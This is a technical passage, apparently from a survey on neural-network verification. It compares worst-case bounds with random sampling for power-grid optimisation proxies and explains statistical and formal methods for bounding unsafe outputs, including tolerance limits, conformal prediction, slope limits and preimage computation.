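For a generator with predicted output p and limits p_min and p_max, the violation is max(p − p_max, p_min − p, 0). This formula and the line flows, which are linear, fit into the mixed-integer program described earlier. The solver returns the largest violation and the loads that cause it. On a laptop, tightening the limits on the units took 3.4 minutes on average, and finding the worst generator and line violations took another 1.4 minutes.

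| Buses | Maximum total load (MW) | Generator violation: worst sample (MW) | Generator violation: worst case (MW) | Line violation: worst sample (MW) | Line violation: worst case (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 315 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 283 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 6,254 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 1,251 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 4,242 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
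| 162 | 7,239 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 23,526 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

The average results did not show how large the violations could be. On the 118-bus grid, the largest generator violation in a typical test case was about 8 MW. The largest in all 100,000 samples was 149 MW, and the worst case over the whole domain was 998 MW, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load. According to the paper's abstract, worst cases were up to ten times larger than sampling found. Most of the ratios are below ten, but the worst-case line violation on the 118-bus grid was 32.7 times the sampled figure. On the 57-bus grid, the worst-case distance from the optimal setting was 18.6 per cent of the generator's range, 37.9 times the sampled figure of 0.5 per cent.

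Random samples rarely come near the corners of a box with many dimensions. If 99 equal loads vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent, their average will fall outside the range from 75 to 85 per cent in only one or two samples in 100,000, although the box allows any average from 60 to 100. Errors in the predicted settings also add up at the slack generator, which had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks.

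To make the calculation faster, the team fixed the state of the roughly 56 per cent of units that were either active on all the samples or inactive on all of them. The guarantees, including the zero line violation for 57 buses, therefore assume that these units never switch anywhere in the box. Samples can't prove this, so the analysis is semiformal. If the assumption is wrong, the true worst cases may be larger than the calculated ones.

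### Training on a wider domain

The worst inputs lay at the edge of the box. Venzke and colleagues recomputed the worst cases for the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids over smaller boxes. When each load could vary only from 68 to 92 per cent of its maximum, every worst case fell below a fifth of its original value. They concluded that developers should train a network on a wider domain than it will operate in. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis later found that doing so also reduces generator violations for alternating current.

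Venzke and colleagues left out loads above 100 per cent because the optimisation problem often has no solution there. If a network must work right up to full load, it is therefore hard to generate training examples from beyond that upper limit.

### The cost of a poor prediction

The distance and cost calculations are harder because they need the true optimum for every combination of loads. Venzke and colleagues added the conditions that define an optimum to the program, which required many more binary variables. They solved the problems for the five smaller grids, where the excess cost was at most 3.8 per cent, but could not solve those for the 162-bus and 300-bus grids within three hours.

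Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, found that the cost calculation doesn't need those conditions. Their solver searches over the loads and any feasible generator settings to maximise the network's cost minus the cost of those settings. The maximum always uses the cheapest settings, because more expensive ones would make the difference smaller.

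Their networks also have final layers that keep each generator within its limits and make total generation equal total demand. Lines can still be overloaded, and the calculation counts overloads as a cost. Each load could vary by 5 per cent independently, on top of a change common to all loads. With a common change of up to 5 per cent, the solver took just under three hours to find the true maximum for 300 buses, which was $651,000.

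With a common change of up to 10 per cent, six hours were not enough to find the exact maximum. The worst input found had an excess cost of $597,000, and the proved upper bound was $3.8 million. The search missed a worse input already known from the smaller domain, which the larger one contains, so the true maximum is at least $651,000. For a grid of 1,354 buses and a common change of up to 20 per cent, the worst input found had an excess cost of $579,000, and the proved upper bound was $236 million.

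### Why alternating current is harder

The full problem, AC optimal power flow, also includes voltage magnitudes and *reactive power*, which supports voltage but delivers no net energy. The active power entering the grid at bus i is

p_i = Σ_j v_i v_j |Y_ij| cos(θ_i − θ_j − δ_ij)

v and θ are the magnitude and angle of the voltage at each bus, and |Y_ij| and δ_ij describe the electrical connection between two buses. Rewriting each voltage as a real and an imaginary part removes the cosine but leaves products of unknown voltages.

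The exact method does not work with these products. Fixing the state of every ReLU unit reduces the DC problem to a linear program, but the AC problem remains non-convex, so the solver has to split the voltage ranges as well. A standard linear relaxation of the product xy, with x and y both between −1 and 1, allows any value from −1 to 1 when x and y are zero. Halving the range of x halves the largest error, but no finite number of splits removes it, whereas a single split at zero makes a ReLU unit exact.

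Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis could still find the worst generator violations, because their networks output the generator settings directly. For the 118-bus grid, the worst violation was 266 MW, and it fell to 141 MW when training also penalised departures from the equations that define an optimum. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) had already reported that such *physics-informed* training reduced worst cases for the DC problem.

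Checking line limits requires the AC power-flow equations. The solver found the worst line violation for a 14-bus grid but could not do so within five hours for grids with 39, 118 or 162 buses, even though the hidden layers had only 20 units each. The pair had also tried convex relaxations, including semidefinite ones, but found them too loose to be useful.

### Tightening a semidefinite relaxation

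Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, tightened semidefinite relaxations. They studied a simpler kind of network, which predicts power and current from voltages, and bounded its largest error against the AC equations. The networks had 25 to 100 ReLU units and modeled grids of 14 to 200 buses.

Their method puts the products of voltages and the on/off variables of the units into one matrix and drops the rank condition. It then restores some of the lost information by using the fact that the product of two nonnegative quantities is also nonnegative. The 14-bus problem has 398 linear constraints, and multiplying them in pairs gives 158,404 further conditions, too many to impose at once. The method therefore solves the problem, adds the conditions that the solution violates most, and repeats. In one run, adding 32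 conditions made about 2,500 others hold as well. Every round gives a valid upper bound.

They gave the commercial solver Gurobi the same computing time on the original problem. For errors in active power, Gurobi's bound was on average 10 times as large as theirs for 14 buses, 2.2 times for 118 and 949 times for 200. Gurobi gave a slightly tighter bound on reactive power for 118 buses. Run times ranged from 12 seconds to about 43 minutes.

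The comparison shows which bound is tighter, but the pair deliberately did not address whether either is tight enough for use. They loosened the solver's tolerances because of numerical trouble, and some runs still failed to converge properly. They described how to extend the method to networks that choose generator settings, but did not test the extension.

### Putting the bounds into training

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, changed the networks to make them easier to bound. They compared two designs. One predicts generator settings and uses a conventional solver to compute the rest of the grid's state. A verifier can't carry linear bounds through that solver, because the solver repeats its calculation until the answer converges. The other design predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas then give every current and power,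 so a verifier can check all the limits.

During training, the team used CROWN to compute an upper bound on each limit's worst violation over the whole box of loads, again 60 to 100 per cent. They added the average of these bounds to the quantity that training minimises. Unlike ordinary penalties, which apply only to the training examples, this one applies to every input in the box. The team began training without it, added the bounds on voltages and currents after 50 passes through the data, and added those on generators after 300. The order matters because narrower ranges for voltage and current tighten the relaxation of their products.

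After training, α,β-CROWN checked whether the violation could exceed a given threshold, and a binary search lowered the threshold as far as possible within 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the larger ones. The table gives the bounds for the voltage-predicting networks without and with the new penalty. The bounds are in "per unit", meaning multiples of a reference value, such as the nominal voltage or, on these grids, 100 MW of power.

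| Buses | Units per layer | Line current | Voltage | Generator active power | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 1.4 → 1.6 |
| 118 | 100 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.3 → 1.5 |
| 300 | 150 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 5.9 → 8.0 |
| 793 | 250 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 19.9 → 28.3 |

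The clearest success is the 57-bus grid, where no permitted load can make the network's predicted voltages overload a line. The bound on the worst violation fell most on another grid, from 3,820 to 4.66, but the starting bound was very loose. It equals 382,000 MW, about 29 times that grid's total load. Among 5,000 test cases, the largest violation was 0.75 without the penalty and 0.76 with it. Training with the penalty made this network far easier to bound, but there is no evidence that it made the generator settings safer.

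The remaining bounds are also too large for some purposes. An operator can clamp a generator setting to its limit, but not a voltage or line current, which depends on the state of the whole grid. A possible voltage violation of 0.35 is 35 per cent of the nominal value, and Giraud and colleagues accept that it might have to be reduced before wide use. The penalty also reduced accuracy on the 793-bus grid, where the average mismatch between predicted and actual active power at individual loads rose from 10.5 to 15.1 per cent.

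Smaller networks may help. Published AC networks for the 118-bus grid have up to 1,024 units per layer, but Khandelwal and colleagues came within 0.05 per cent of the optimal cost with two layers of 50 units. A comparable network with layers of 472 units was 0.55 per cent away. They expect the smaller network to be easier to verify but did not run a verifier on it. Clipping its outputs removed every limit violation but left an average power-balance error of 0.04 per unit, so the clipped values were still physically impossible for the grid.

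### Inner and outer bounds on the same grid

In the DC studies, the solver often found the exact worst case, so the gap measures how much sampling missed. In the AC studies, the true worst case is usually unknown. For voltage on the 793-bus grid, it lies somewhere between 0.05, the worst value found in testing, and 0.35, the proved bound.

A directed search can find much worse inputs than random sampling. Chen and colleagues followed the gradient of the excess cost from many starting points. For 300 buses and a common load change of up to 1 per cent, the search took 7 seconds and came within 0.4 per cent of the true maximum. At 5 per cent, the search fell 12 per cent short. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) also found inputs that cause large errors in a model of AC power flow.

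The newest grid models have so far undergone only tests of this kind. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (Nair, Peng and Ravindran, 2026) tested GridSFM-Open, a model meant to work on many different grids, by changing how the data described a grid without changing the grid itself. Renumbering the buses of a 14-bus grid changed one prediction of reactive power by 30 megavolt-amperes reactive. Changes to the software removed this error without retraining, but the test covers only the cases the team tried.

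Power grids are unusually well suited to whole-domain analysis. As in collision avoidance, the domain is a box of measured quantities. The grid's equations define the right answer even for loads that nobody has tried, whereas no formula gives the right steering angle for every camera image. Numerical limits define the safe set, so an analyst can measure how large a violation is and distinguish one of 3 MW from one of 1,000 MW.

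Even for a power grid, the box may be too large, as it can be for collision avoidance. Giraud and colleagues trained on loads that tend to rise and fall together, as real ones do, but their bounds let each load vary independently. The box also leaves out changes to the grid. Venzke and colleagues assumed a fixed layout, so their bounds no longer apply once a line goes out of service.

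## Sampling the domain and stating a confidence

On the 118-bus power grid, the largest generator violation among 100,000 random loads was 149 MW, but the worst case is nearly seven times larger. Sampling is still useful because it works on any network that someone can run and supports a precise statement about how common large violations are. If 100,000 new random loads never cause a violation above 149 MW, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 0.003 per cent of all loads do. That small fraction can still include the worst case.

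### The unsafe share of the domain

An engineer chooses a probability distribution over the input domain X, such as the uniform distribution on a box. Let p be the probability that an input drawn from this distribution gives an output outside the safe set S. Under the uniform distribution, p is the fraction of the box's volume where the network's output is unsafe. The engineer draws n inputs independently, runs the network on each and finds no unsafe output.

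If p were ε or more, each run would have been safe with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and all n runs with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n. This is no greater than δ when

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

The engineer can then claim, with confidence 1 − δ, that p is below ε. For 95 per cent confidence, ln δ is about −3, and for small ε, ln(1 − ε) is about −ε, so n is about 3/ε.

| Unsafe share below | Samples for 95% confidence | Time at a million runs per second | Samples for 99.9999% confidence |
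|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 2,995 | 0.003 seconds | 13,809 |
| 10^-5 | 299,572 | 0.3 seconds | 1.4 million |
| 10^-9 | 3.0 billion | 50 minutes | 13.8 billion |

Reducing δ from 1 in 20 to 1 in a million takes less than five times as many samples. The same reduction in ε takes 50,000 times as many, because n grows in proportion to 1/ε. Neither the number of inputs nor the size of the network appears in the formula.

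Here 95 per cent confidence means that a network with an unsafe share of ε or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. The probability that p is below ε is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on how common unsafe networks were to begin with. The formula requires fresh samples, so it no longer applies if developers retrain a network after a failure and test it again on the same inputs.

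Even when some outputs are unsafe, engineers may want a limit on the unsafe share. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, describe the general test, called the *holdout method*. If k of n outputs are unsafe, the limit is the largest ε for which

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(n−j) ≥ δ

At 95 per cent confidence, the number of samples needed rises from about 3/ε with no unsafe outputs to 4.7/ε with one and 6.3/ε with two.

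*SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking networks by sampling, uses a different formula, n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). This limits the error in the whole estimated distribution of outputs, whatever its shape. With ε = 10^-3 and 95 per cent confidence, it requires 1.8 million samples instead of 2,995.

### The share of outputs below the sampled maximum

The same reasoning works when nobody has yet chosen a safe limit. Suppose a random output lies below some value q with probability R. The largest of n sampled outputs is below q only if all n are, which happens with probability R^n. So with confidence 1 − R^n, at least a fraction R of the output distribution lies at or below the sampled maximum.

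The statistician Samuel Wilks published this kind of result, called a *tolerance limit*, in 1941. It requires no knowledge of the distribution's shape. According to *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, Herbert Robbins later proved that only the ordered sample values can provide such limits.

With R = 0.95, 59 samples give 95 per cent confidence. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, describe the largest output from 59 runs as a widely used limit in nuclear safety analysis. In the running example, the true maximum is 2 and 95 per cent of outputs lie below 1.81, so 59 random runs have a 95 per cent chance of including an output above 1.81.

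Covering both ends of the range takes more samples. The interval between the smallest and largest outputs contains at least a share R of the distribution with confidence

1 − nR^(n−1) + (n − 1)R^n

For 95 per cent coverage at 95 per cent confidence, n is 93. With 59 samples the confidence is only 80 per cent.

In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) used the one-sided formula to identify regions of a domain that are probably safe. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) applied the same formula to both ends of an interval at once, which overstates the confidence.

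A later sample can also exceed the sampled maximum. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, point out that the next sample exceeds the largest of N with probability 1/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest. After 10,000 runs, another 10,000 have an even chance of producing a larger value.

### A unit that random samples miss

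Both results bound a share under a chosen distribution. They do not bound the image. To see the difference, add a third hidden unit to the example network:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) + 100 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.99)

At the corner (1, 1), the new unit adds 1 to the output, which raises the maximum from 2 to 3. The unit is active only where x1 + x2 exceeds 1.99, a triangle with an area of 0.00005. The square domain has an area of 4, so the triangle makes up 0.00125 per cent of it.

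The probability that 10,000 uniform samples all miss the triangle is (1 − 0.0000125)^10,000, or 88 per cent. If they all miss, every run gives the same output as the original network, and the engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.03 per cent of inputs produce an output above 2. The claim is true, but the image is [0, 3]. The engineer would need about 240,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of hitting the triangle at least once.

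The choice of distribution matters as much as the number of samples. If both inputs stay between 0.98 and 1 in service, the new unit is active for 12.5 per cent of input pairs, which is 10,000 times its share under the uniform distribution. Uniform sampling would not reveal this difference, however many samples were drawn, unless someone also checked where the real inputs lie.

### Turning samples into a proved bound

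Samples can prove something about the whole image if, as with the global robustness proof described earlier, there is a proved limit on how much the output can change between them. A *slope limit*, or Lipschitz constant, covers every distance at once. It is a number L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for all inputs x and x′, where d is the largest difference between them in any coordinate.

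In each linear region of the original example, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most 2, so L = 2. If we divide the square into 400 cells with sides of 0.1 and run the network at the centre of each, the largest output is 1.9. Every input is within 0.05 of a centre in both coordinates, which proves that no output can exceed 1.9 + 2 × 0.05 = 2.0. In this example, that bound equals the network's true maximum.

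The altered network's largest sampled value on this grid is also 1.9, because the new unit is inactive at every centre. But the unit raises the slope limit to 202, so the bound becomes 1.9 + 202 × 0.05 = 12. This bound is still valid, but it is four times the true maximum, and an engineer can tell from it that the grid is too coarse. A uniform grid would need about 4.1 million cells to bring the bound within 0.1 of the largest sampled value.

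A separate slope limit for each cell works much better. The new unit can be active only in the corner cell, so the slope limit is still 2 in the other 399 cells. Dividing the corner cell into 100 smaller ones and running the network at their centres gives a bound of exactly 3, with 499 cells in all. This is branch and bound again, with slope limits in place of linear bounds.

The slope limit needs a proof, and the easy proof can give a limit well above the true slope. It finds the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit in each layer, then multiplies these sums across the layers. For the original example, this gives 2 × 2 = 4 instead of 2. For the earlier function t repeated ten times, it gives about 60 million, while the true slope is 1,024.

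Estimating the slope from samples is quicker but loses the guarantee. In 88 per cent of cases, 10,000 random inputs all miss the small triangle, and the steepest slope among them is 2. Using that slope with the 400-cell grid would give a false bound of 2.0, since the network's output reaches 3.

### How the number of cells grows

Twenty divisions for each input give 400 cells for two inputs, but the number multiplies by 20 with every further input.

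| Inputs | Cells | Time at a million runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.0004 seconds |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 3.2 seconds |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 119 days |
| 84 | 1.9 × 10^109 | 6 × 10^95 years |

Random sampling doesn't avoid this growth. Marzari and colleagues' 2025 paper combines random samples with a slope limit L to bound the error Δ in a sampled minimum. The number of samples needed for d inputs is proportional to (L/Δ)^d. Their formula assumes that a whole ball around the true minimum fits inside the domain. If the minimum is at a corner of a box, only 1/2^d of the ball fits, so the number of samples can be 2^d times larger. For the altered network and an error of 0.1, random sampling needs about 49 million runs for 95 per cent confidence, whereas the uniform grid gives certainty with 4.1 million.

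In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) proved that such growth is unavoidable for a related problem. They asked how many random starting states are needed to estimate the complete set of final states of a system that evolves over time. An estimate may miss final states that together have little probability but are far from all the others, so they measured error by *Hausdorff distance*, the greatest distance from any point in either the estimated or the true set to the nearest point in the other.

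For a system with n state variables, the number of samples needed for an error of r grows roughly as (e^(LT)/r)^n, where T is the duration and L limits how quickly nearby trajectories separate. Liu and colleagues proved that no way of processing independent samples can improve on this growth in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Their result that enough samples will succeed also requires that the starting set have no thin spikes and that the sampling not neglect any part of it.

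They then simulated robot arms and compared uniform sampling with a search that moves starting points towards informative places. For an arm with two joints and four state variables, halving the error takes about 12 times as many uniform samples, or 7 times as many with the search, according to their fitted curves. With four joints and eight variables, the factors are about 65 for uniform sampling and 23 for the search.

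### Scenario, conformal and extreme-value methods

When a grid is too large, the remaining methods give up either certainty or coverage of the whole domain.

| Method | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout test | Fresh, independent samples | A limit, with stated confidence, on the share of outputs outside a fixed set |
| Scenario optimisation | Independent samples and a set with few adjustable parameters | The same kind of limit for a set fitted to those samples |
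| Conformal prediction | Future inputs follow the sampled distribution | A set that contains the next output with a stated average probability |
| Extreme-value estimate | The largest outputs follow a regular pattern beyond the samples | An estimate of rare or extreme outputs |
| Adversarial search | Usually access to the network's gradients | Real outputs, and so an inner bound |
| Slope limit with a grid | A proved slope limit | A proved outer bound |

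*Scenario optimisation* fits the smallest set of a chosen shape around the sampled outputs. For a network with two outputs, the shape might be a rectangle, which has four adjustable numbers. Using the same samples to fit and check a set is risky, because the samples that determine its edges cannot also test it. The formula allows for this. According to *From Global to Local* (2026), a sufficient number of samples for a problem with d parameters is

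N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

where 1 − β is the confidence. For a rectangle that misses at most 1 per cent of outputs, with a one-in-a-million chance of error, N is 3,564.

This formula applies only to convex optimisation problems. For shapes that make the problem non-convex, engineers can count how many samples determine the fitted set, but *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) notes that this means refitting the set without each sample in turn. A holdout test on fresh samples avoids this refitting.

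*Conformal prediction* starts with an existing set and adjusts its size:

1. Choose a score that measures how far an output lies outside the set.
2. Run the network on K fresh inputs and sort their scores.
3. Enlarge or shrink the set so that its edge is at the score with rank (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If the next input comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 possible ranks, so its output falls inside the set with probability at least 1 − α. With K = 99 and α = 0.05, the edge of the set is at the 95th smallest score. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies conformal prediction to networks that label every pixel of an image. By design, the method leaves out the most extreme scores, which may include those of the dangerous outputs.

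The stated probability is also an average over many possible sets of K samples. With K = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the coverage obtained from a single set of samples usually lies between about 93.5 and 96.5 per cent. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes this average guarantee from a stronger one that holds, with a stated confidence, for the particular samples drawn.

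Dietrich and colleagues compared the stronger guarantees from the holdout method and conformal prediction on a simulated oscillator. They fitted an ellipse to 1,500 final states, then tested it on fresh samples, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance that the resulting bound would be wrong. With 1,500 fresh samples, the holdout method showed that at most 2.3 per cent of final states would fall outside the ellipse, compared with 2.8 per cent for conformal prediction. With 15,000, the limits were 0.73 and 0.84 per cent.

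The difference arises because a conformal error rate must be chosen before seeing the samples. An earlier study wrongly based it on the number of misses. Dietrich and colleagues corrected this by making the guarantee hold for every possible number of misses at once, which loosens the limit. They recommend holdout tests or scenario optimisation for a guarantee with a stated confidence, and see conformal prediction as a way to improve a poor initial set.

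All three methods depend on the distribution of the samples. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) extends scenario optimisation to inaccurate samples and to future distributions that differ from the sampled one by a limited amount, but an engineer still has to justify that limit.

*Extreme-value methods* try to estimate outputs beyond the largest sample. Under mild conditions, values above a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which is fitted to the largest samples. Junike and Oesting tested this on a network that prices stock options from five inputs. They drew 100 test sets of 100,000 contracts each and estimated how often the network's price was wrong by more than 0.33 US cents. The estimates averaged 0.26 per cent, compared with a true figure of 0.25 per cent.

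The estimates were accurate for errors with a probability down to about 0.01 per cent, but not for rarer ones. An error with a probability of 0.01 per cent would still occur about ten times in a test set of 100,000 samples, so the method became unreliable before it reached errors too rare to appear in the test set.

Marzari and colleagues (2025) sample the range of each hidden unit, add a safety margin calculated with a related formula, and use the result in place of the proved limits l and u in linear bounds. In their small demonstration, the true output range was −33 to 18.9. The proved linear bounds were −42 and 24.3, and the sampled ranges, without the margin, tightened them to −34.4 and 24.2. The method is semiformal because its bounds hold only if the ranges it uses contain every value the hidden units can take.

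The printed formula for the margin has the wrong exponent. It divides the gap between the two smallest samples by (1 − p)^(−a) − 1, where p is the permitted chance of error and a describes how the distribution thins out near its end. The exponent should be −1/a. For an output that rises linearly away from a minimum at a single point, a equals the number of inputs. With ten inputs and p = 0.05, the margin should be about 194 times the gap, but the printed formula gives 1.5 times.

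When 10,000 runs all miss the small triangle, the original and altered networks produce identical data. Any method that uses only those data, even a correct formula, must give the same answer for both networks, although one has a maximum of 2 and the other 3.

### Searching for the worst output

*Adversarial search* uses each result to choose the next input. The simplest version follows the gradient, moving the input in the direction that raises the output fastest. In the altered network, a search that starts in the top triangle of the square moves up to the edge and then along it to (1, 1), where the output is 3. Searches that start elsewhere nearly always stop at an output of 2 or 0. Since a quarter of random starting points lie in the top triangle, ten searches have a 94 per cent chance of finding the maximum, while 10,000 random samples have a 12 per cent chance of even one hit.

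The search succeeds because the slope happens to lead to the corner. If the added unit were 300 · ReLU(−x1 − x2 − 1.99), the output would instead reach 3 at (−1, −1). The slope nearby is zero or leads away from that corner, so a gradient search would find it only if it started inside the small triangle.

Roy and colleagues measured the difference between search and random testing on 120 simulated neural networks that do part of their calculation with light. The domain was a box of 32 physical quantities, such as lens alignment and leakage between neighbouring pixels, each allowed to vary within a tolerance. The team looked for the combination of values within those tolerances that gave the largest error.

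In all 120 models, search found a device whose error was 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest error among 1,000 random devices. Search had a larger budget of 16,256 runs, which might explain part of its advantage, but it still found a larger error in all 24 models where the team gave uniform sampling the same budget. In four models, the error found by search was 1.45 to 2.12 times the largest among 100,000 random devices. When the team tested the search's settings with new random manufacturing errors, the advantage over 200 random devices remained in 116 of the 120 models.

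Random testing sometimes missed errors that a search found. For 11 models of a heat exchanger, none of 1,000 random devices had an error above 1 per cent in mean pressure, but a search found a device that did. These models had also passed the 59-run test used in nuclear safety. Extreme-value estimates also failed for two of the four tasks, because the fitted distribution ended below an error that the search had already found.

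A search gives only an inner bound, so the true worst case could be larger. Roy and colleagues also computed outer bounds for two models. When they shrank every tolerance to 0.5 per cent of its normal size, the outer bound was at most 1.09 times the largest error found. With tolerances at their normal size, it was more than 600 million times the largest error found.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

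Suppose a system may fail no more than once in a billion hours. At 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years with one system, or 342 years with a thousand running together.

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as developers correct faults, because these require too much testing as well. Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Showing that cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without one. *Assessing Safety-Critical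 Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a RAND study that made this kind of calculation.

A computer can run a small network three billion times in 50 minutes, but that is too few runs to show that a network making ten decisions a second fails only once in a billion hours. Such a network makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If they failed independently, the target would be 2.8 × 10^-14 failures per decision, which takes about 10^14 samples to show. A thousand machines could run that many in about 30 hours if each ran the network a million times a second.

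Obtaining the samples is harder. A computer can generate random loads for a power grid, but real camera images come from driving. Successive images are also similar, so a million of them provide much less evidence than a million independent ones. Someone also has to judge whether each output was safe. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that a car braking without incident does not show that braking was necessary. An assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually with a simulation.

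One response is *importance sampling*, which means sampling dangerous situations more often and correcting for this in the calculation. In the altered network, an engineer who suspects the corner could sample only the square from 0.98 to 1, which makes up 0.01 per cent of the domain. Each sample has a 12.5 per cent chance of activating the new unit, so 23 samples give a 95 per cent chance of activating it at least once. Multiplying 12.5 per cent by 0.01 per cent gives the share of the whole domain where the unit is active. But the engineer has to know where to look, because samples from the corner can't reveal a spike elsewhere.

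Another response is to count other evidence, such as design reviews and proofs. *Conservative Bayesian inference* starts with a limited claim about what that evidence supports, then assumes the least favourable belief consistent with it. Suppose the evidence justifies 90 per cent confidence that a system fails at most once in ten billion hours. The least favourable belief assigns the remaining 10 per cent to a failure rate just above the limit of once in a billion hours. Reaching 95 per cent confidence in that limit then takes 830 million hours without a failure instead of three billion. An assessor who began with 95 per cent confidence would need no testing.

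For very low failure rates, nearly all the assurance must therefore come from the earlier evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) acknowledges that this evidence would have to support very strong prior beliefs, and presents the method as sufficient for less extreme requirements. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is more hopeful that high initial confidence could make the required testing feasible, but adds that all the testing must use the same software version. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that failures in consecutive tests add more to the testing needed than the same number of separate failures.

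Salako and Muhammad showed that records that count a classifier's failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. They also describe work on staged deployment, in which a developer limits the early risk and expands the system's use as the record of safe operation grows.

Redundancy reduces the reliability that designers have to demonstrate for each component. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) proposed redundancy for driverless freight trains that detect obstacles by camera. Their design has three modules with two channels each, and the train goes into a safe state unless all three modules agree. They combined statistical tests of the networks with a model of the whole system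 and calculated fewer than 10^-7 hazards per hour for trains travelling at up to 120 kilometres per hour.

The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. If two channels each fail once in 10,000 cases, they would both fail once in 100 million, and 30,000 tests of each channel are enough to support the individual rates. But if 1 per cent of one channel's failures also affect the other, perhaps because fog hides the obstacle from both cameras, they fail together once in a million cases. Butler and Finelli had raised the same objection to separately written versions of a program, and argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

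## Which inputs lead to an unsafe output

The running example has image [0, 2]. If outputs above 1.5 count as hazardous, the image shows that some inputs are unsafe, but not which ones or how much of the square they cover. A second network, y = 200 · ReLU(x1 − 0.99), has the same image on the same square, but its output exceeds 1.5 on only 0.125 per cent of the square, compared with 14 per cent for the running example. An engineer who wants to retrain a network, restrict its operating conditions or monitor its inputs has to know where the unsafe inputs are.

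The set of inputs that f maps into a set U of outputs is the *preimage* of U:

f⁻¹(U) = { x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ U }

If U contains the unsafe outputs, the safety claim f(X) ⊆ S holds exactly when this preimage is empty.

### The preimage of the example network

*The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) computes preimages exactly by working backwards through the layers. To undo a layer's weights and bias, the method substitutes z = Wx + b into the inequalities on z, so Cz ≤ d becomes CWx ≤ d − Cb. To undo ReLU, it treats each pattern of active and inactive units as a separate case, so the condition h1 + h2 > 1.5 in the example gives four cases.

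| Active units | Unsafe inputs | Shape | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | x1 > 0.75, with x2 between −x1 and x1 | Trapezoid | 7/16 |
| h1 | x1 + x2 > 1.5, with x2 above x1 | Triangle at the top right | 1/16 |
| h2 | x1 − x2 > 1.5, with x2 below −x1 | Triangle at the bottom right | 1/16 |
| None | None, because y = 0 | – | 0 |

The three pieces have a total area of 9/16. The square has an area of 4, so 9/64 of the domain is unsafe.

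A preimage can be far more complicated than the image. The function t(x), introduced earlier, maps [0, 1] onto itself however many times a network applies it. But the output exceeds 0.5 on 512 separate intervals after ten applications, and on about 7 × 10^44 after 150, which is too many for any algorithm to list.

### Why counting is harder than finding

A verifier determines whether any input violates a property. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) ask how many inputs do. They treat inputs as discrete, as they are in a computer, and call the share that violates the property the *violation rate*. In their small example, two input variables each range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and 8,951 of the 10,201 combinations violate the property, a rate of 87.7 per cent.

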